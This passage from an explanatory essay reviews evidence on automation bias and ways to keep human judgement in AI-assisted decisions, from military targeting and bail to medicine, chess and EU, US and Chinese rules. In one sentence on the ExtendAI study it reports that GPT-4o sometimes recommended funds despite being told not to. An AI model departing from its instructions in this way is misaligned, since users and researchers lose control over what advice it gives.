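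The claims about AI come from press reports. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-supported targeting system, had recommended the school as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's investigation, in which officials involved in an internal review blamed outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI. The newsletter's headline mentions only AI. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

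Even if all of this is true, an analyst working without AI might have made the same mistake about the school from the same outdated images. To show that the staff relied too much on AI, investigators would need to know what the staff could have checked, how much time they had, and whether any information in front of them contradicted the recommendation. The Yeshiva World reports that the US command for the region has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These AI checks will help only if they use newer or different information.

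### What simulations and field data can establish

According to Posner and Saran, a 2018 study of bail in New York by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that a statistical model predicted flight risk better than judges did, and that using it in their place could have cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. That estimate assumes that the model's decisions take effect. In Dane County and Virginia, judges could ignore the scores, and the benefits did not appear. Only a field study can show what happens once judges have an algorithm, because a simulation like the New York one estimates what the algorithm could achieve.

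A field result may not carry over to other courts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to recommendations in different ways, and examines how those differences change the effect an experiment would measure. A score that had little effect in Wisconsin might have a larger one, good or bad, where judges follow it closely.

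Laboratory experiments are better for isolating causes. Holbrook and colleagues could change a robot's body and speech while keeping its advice random, which no army could do with real targets. Their results show that people can defer to random advice, and that making the robot more human-like adds little to this deference in this task. We cannot tell from these results how often a trained team with legal advisers would do the same.

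Reports of military failures describe real operations but leave out the successes. If analysts rejected 99 wrong targets for every one they accepted, the public would probably hear only about the one they accepted. An armed force could estimate how often its staff catch errors, with and without the AI, by planting known errors in its exercises and counting how many are caught.

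## Designs and rules meant to keep human judgement in play

If an armed force planted errors in its exercises and found that staff caught few of them, it could buy a more accurate AI or change how the AI gives advice. Most proposals for changing how the AI gives advice would delay its answer or withhold part of it, so that people have to think more for themselves. Others would use a model of the person to decide what to show.

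| Design | What the person sees | Information about the person that the system uses |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | The full answer, after giving their own | None |
| Forced pause | The full answer, after a delay | None |
| Hypothesis-driven support | Evidence for and against each option | The options they are considering |
| ExtendAI | Comments on their plan | The plan and their reasons for it |
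| Attention signal | A warning that this decision matters | None |
| Value-aware advice | An answer chosen for what they will do next | A prediction of their later decisions |
| Adaptive support | A full answer, part of one or nothing | Their knowledge and their taste for hard thinking |

### Deciding first and forced pauses

A radiologist who reads a scan before she sees the AI's answer cannot use that answer as an anchor. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested this design and two others, one that made participants wait for the AI's advice and one that made them click to see it. Miller (2023) reports in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that these designs slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve performance, and that participants liked them least.

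People who decide first also tend to reject good advice, which may explain why performance did not improve. The clinicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's often kept their wrong answers. In the cognitive surrender study, puzzle solvers could consult a chatbot before answering, and they usually followed it whether it was right or wrong.

Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time on her own, her errors are independent of the AI's, and each case has two possible answers. If she decides first, she behaves much as those clinicians did, correcting 30% of her wrong answers when the AI is right and giving up 12% of her right ones when it is wrong. If she sees the advice first, she behaves like the puzzle solvers and follows 93% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. With *a* as the AI's accuracy, her own accuracy is then:

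deciding first: 0.66 + 0.165*a*

seeing the advice first: 0.20 + 0.73*a*

With an AI that is right 70% of the time, deciding before seeing the advice gives 78% accuracy, and seeing the advice first gives 71%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, deciding first gives 81% and seeing the advice first gives 86%. The two orders give equal accuracy when the AI is right about 81% of the time. That threshold combines the habits of very different people on very different tasks, so no hospital should adopt it. But if deciding first makes doctors stubborn, it will help most when the AI is weak and may do harm when the AI is strong.

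A forced pause adds time to every case. If a radiologist reads 100 scans a day and waits 20 seconds for each answer, she spends about 33 minutes a day waiting. If the AI gets five of those scans wrong, she has waited almost seven minutes for each error she might catch. She also gains no new information during the wait unless she spends it studying the scan.

### Evidence without a verdict

Miller would have the AI give no recommendation. He compares two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. A medical aid modelled on Prudence would let a doctor enter pneumonia as a possible diagnosis and show her which findings support or count against it. She could then enter heart failure and compare the two.

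Miller bases the design on research showing that experts often use intuition to arrive at a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. He therefore does not want an aid to suppress intuition, which can be faster and more accurate than slow analysis. He recommends the design for important, infrequent decisions that allow time to explore, so it would not suit a radiologist with 100 scans to read.

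When Miller described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but this is weak evidence of what a tired doctor would choose at work.

He also argues that people cannot rely too much on a recommendation they never receive. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that challenges this, in which people chose between two exercise plans for a fictional person. Some participants saw only an explanation, such as that pilates helps with flexibility, and not which plan the AI recommended. Among participants who scored low on enjoyment of hard thinking, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, but they followed the AI's errors more often.

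The explanations always favoured one plan, so participants could work out the recommendation. Miller's design would give evidence on both sides. But if an aid lists five findings for pneumonia and one against, the doctor can still tell that it favours pneumonia.

Tests with pilots are more encouraging. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, describe a study of pilots choosing an airport for a diverted flight. Pilots found it harder to gather the relevant information than to interpret it. They found an AI that highlighted problems at nearby airports more acceptable than one that recommended an airport, and it led to less overreliance. They decided faster with both kinds of help. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, concludes that recommendations can be useful but should come late in the process. His other experiments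 found that overreliance was worst on hard decisions and after repeated use, so a short trial with easy cases could make an aid look safer than it is.

### Comments on the person's own plan

Reicherts and colleagues built ExtendAI, which comments on the user's reasoning instead of offering its own. Their 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, managed a portfolio of funds for an imaginary, cautious 40-year-old. With ExtendAI, they wrote what they planned to buy and sell, and why. OpenAI's GPT-4o then inserted comments into their text, for example about risks they had overlooked. The researchers instructed it not to recommend particular funds, but it occasionally did. With RecommendAI, the alternative, participants pressed a button and received a list of suggested trades. Everyone used both systems, in random order.

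| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time taken | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Workload score (higher means harder) | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Countries added to the portfolio, on average | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Participants who preferred it | 10 | 11 |

ExtendAI took twice as long, mostly because participants spent more than eight minutes writing. An extra nine minutes may be acceptable when a doctor is allocating a kidney, but not when she is reading a routine scan.

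It is unclear whether the extra time led to better decisions. Portfolios became slightly more diverse by country with ExtendAI, but the difference was small compared with the variation between participants. RecommendAI did slightly better at spreading money across industries. Reicherts and colleagues did not test whether any of the differences could be due to chance. Participants' satisfaction also depended on market prices that the researchers had invented. Still, the gap between confidence and later satisfaction with RecommendAI suggests that some people had accepted trades they did not fully understand.

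Comments on a person's own plan can also reinforce it. One participant admitted looking for sentences that confirmed their strategy, and another warned that such confirmation would lead to overconfidence. Participants who had thought their plans through most carefully tended to get the least from the comments. Such an aid may work best before the user has settled on a plan.

### A warning instead of an answer

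An attention signal tells people only that a decision is important. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested such signals with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged such moments, and in the rest it gave no help.

Both kinds of help were better than none. Telling players the best move improved that move more than warning them that the position was critical, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over their next moves. After a warning, they played the following moves better. Among expert players, warnings provided more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move. Weaker players gained less from warnings, presumably because knowing that a position is critical does not help someone who cannot find the right move.

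Poulidis and colleagues think that receiving the answer interrupted the players' thinking and reduced their effort. Another possible explanation is that the best move led to positions the players did not understand, since they would not have chosen it themselves. If the first explanation is right, designers should withhold more answers, but if the second is right, they should recommend moves that the player can follow up.

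Chess also makes attention signals look more useful than they would be in a hospital, because a computer can identify critical moments in a game very reliably. A hospital system would miss some critical moments, and a doctor who had come to depend on warnings might be less alert when none appeared. The students in Skitka's flight simulation often missed events that their monitor failed to flag.

### Using a model of the user

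Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested advice that players could follow up. A chess engine recommends the move that would be best if the player made no mistakes afterwards. Their system recommends the one that gives this player the best average result. If *Q*(*s*, *m*) is the average result when the player makes move *m* in position *s* and then plays on as usual, the system picks the move with the highest *Q*. The benefit of stepping in is:

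Δ(*s*, *m*) = *Q*(*s*, *m*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the average result if the player chooses the move. For example, a sacrifice might win 95% of games with perfect play but only 45% when this player has to finish the attack. A simple exchange might win 75% with perfect play and 60% when this player finishes the game. The engine would recommend the sacrifice, and the value-aware system would recommend the exchange.

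To estimate these values, Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from human games, with the player's rating as one of its inputs. They used the same approach as the chess program Maia, but the human-like predictions only help to choose the advice, which need not be a move that a person would make.

In simulated games with a single piece of advice, value-aware moves raised the win rate compared with the engine's moves by just over 2% for beginners rated 800 and by about 0.3% for strong players rated 2400. Confirming such small differences with real people would take tens of thousands of games, so the researchers chose positions where they expected an advantage of at least 20% and had 20 people play 600 games from them. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the value-aware move than after the engine's. The gap was more than 35% in the weakest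 group, but the best players did equally well with either move.

These gaps are much larger than players could expect in ordinary games because of how the positions were chosen. Players also had no chance to reject the advice, because each game began after the recommended move. A doctor might reject a treatment that looked second best, even if she was more likely to carry it out well.

The idea could still matter in medicine. The most effective drug may require daily blood tests that a busy clinic often forgets, so a slightly weaker drug could be safer there. But an aid that kept helping could remind the clinic about the tests. Similarly, in the simulations, the engine's moves became the better advice when the system intervened often, because the system could also supply the moves that followed. Value-aware advice was better only when the system intervened on up to about 5% of moves for players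 rated 2400, or up to half of moves for players rated 800.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues used a simpler model of the user to decide how much help to give. For each question about exercise plans, their system could offer no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. It learned from data on 142 earlier participants which option worked best in each of 64 situations. Each situation combined the type of question, whether the AI was right, the participant's initial knowledge and record on similar questions, and their need for cognition (how much they enjoy hard thinking).

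The training rewarded the system according to:

*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*

*p* is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise. *d* is defined the same way for a later question that the participant answers without help. Setting λ to 0 trains the system to improve decisions now, and setting λ to 1 trains the system to teach the participant.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, the version trained for accuracy led to better decisions than always showing a recommendation and explanation. In the first, participants with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI. In the second, those with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI. The version trained to teach was less successful, helping people with a low need for cognition learn more than the accuracy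 version did in the first experiment but not in the second.

The accuracy results have a serious limitation, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge. The system often gave no help when the AI was wrong, using information about the AI's errors that no hospital would have.

If a person follows every recommendation they see, withholding one helps only when the person is more likely than the AI to be right. Suppose an AI is right on 71 of 100 questions, and a person alone would be right on 59% of any set of them. If the system always shows its recommendation, the person gets 71 right. Withholding only the 29 wrong recommendations raises that to about 88, but withholding 29 at random lowers it to about 68. A real system would have to use the AI's confidence to decide which recommendations to withhold, and some models are about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

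In both systems, a model of the user improved the help people received, which supports part of the case for cognitive AI. But neither system simulates human memory, since one used a network trained on past games and the other used a table of 64 situations.

### The European Union's rule on automation bias

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in courts and medical devices. It does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Under Article 14, the company that develops a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. It must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency called automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a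 cognitive bias, and it names no other.

VDE, a German engineering association, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure. The text Laux and Ruschemeier quote is weaker because it concerns awareness of the bias, and people can be aware of a bias and still have it. Skitka's students and the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice even though they had been warned.

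Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act puts the duty in the wrong place. The developer has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. The hospital has a separate duty to choose competent people for oversight, but that does not give them more time. Enforcement is also difficult because, to show that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided, which is often unknown.

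The Act has a stricter rule for some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer accepts half of all false matches, a quarter will get past both when their errors are independent, but half will when the same lookalikes fool both reviewers.

None of these oversight rules applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include criminal proceedings (AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator,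 *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). They will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

The amendment also weakened a rule on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. However, the law firm Arthur Cox reports that under draft guidelines from the European Commission, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer.

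A technical standard will probably determine what developers do in practice. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, described the European standard on oversight as still under development last December. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the requirements can change with the evidence.

### American, Chinese and company rules

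American law exempts some medical decision aids from regulation as medical devices. To qualify, a program must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the program. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The exemption is therefore based on the assumption that doctors judge advice better when they can inspect the reasons for it. The experiments on explanations support this assumption only for some tasks.

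In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the Food and Drug Administration warned that automation bias was more likely when software gave a single answer instead of a list of options, or when a decision was urgent. The claim about single answers is doubtful. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice more often when they saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, although the evidence came from only a few cases. Revised guidance from January 2026 is more permissive about single recommendations when only one option is medically appropriate.

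In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft required providers to tell users that they were dealing with AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and step in if they showed signs of dependence. These rules are aimed at companion chatbots, so they would do little to stop a doctor from trusting a prescription checker too much.

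AI developers publish rules of their own. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and a section added in October 2025 discourages them from fostering isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for computer code but does not want to learn how to write it.

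That standard resembles the one that supporters of cognitive alignment use, and it is hard to apply to decision aids. A doctor might endorse relying on an AI because she overestimates its accuracy. Telling users that they are dealing with an AI does not solve this problem. The analysts who worked with Claude Code knew it was an AI, and they still adopted its position on most decisions.

### Testing whether reviewers catch errors

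Many of these rules assume that a person who reviews an AI's output will catch its mistakes. Buçinca told Harvard's engineering school that human oversight could fail unless designers pay attention to how people and AI interact. The results for doctors support her. In the mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. Reviewers can also introduce errors by overruling an accurate AI when it is right.

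Regulators could require evidence that oversight works, instead of evidence that a reviewer exists. How often reviewers overrule the AI is the simplest figure available, but it is not enough to show this. Suppose an AI gets two of 100 cases wrong and the reviewer overrules it twice. She may have corrected both errors, making all 100 answers right, or changed two right answers to wrong ones, leaving 96 right.

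A better test would plant known errors among ordinary cases. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether staff notice. If reviewers catch about half of the planted errors, a hospital would need roughly 96 of them to estimate the catch rate to within 10 percentage points. To find 96 real errors by an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, it would have to establish the right answer in about 9,600 cases. The planted errors would have to be rare enough not to make staff unusually alert, and the hospital would have to remove them before they affected any patient.

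The same test should include cases in which the AI is right, to measure how often reviewers reject good advice. It should also include cases without any AI output, to show whether staff still have the skill to check the AI's work. A regulator would also need results from a normal workload, because a reviewer who catches most errors in a quiet room may catch far fewer at the end of a night shift.

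A hospital can't plant errors in decisions that have no right answer, such as how to weigh two patients' claims to a kidney. It could instead use invented cases and randomly vary which defensible option the AI recommends, as the researchers did with the data analysts. If doctors' choices changed with the AI's recommendation most of the time, the hospital could no longer assume that the doctors were making those judgements themselves.
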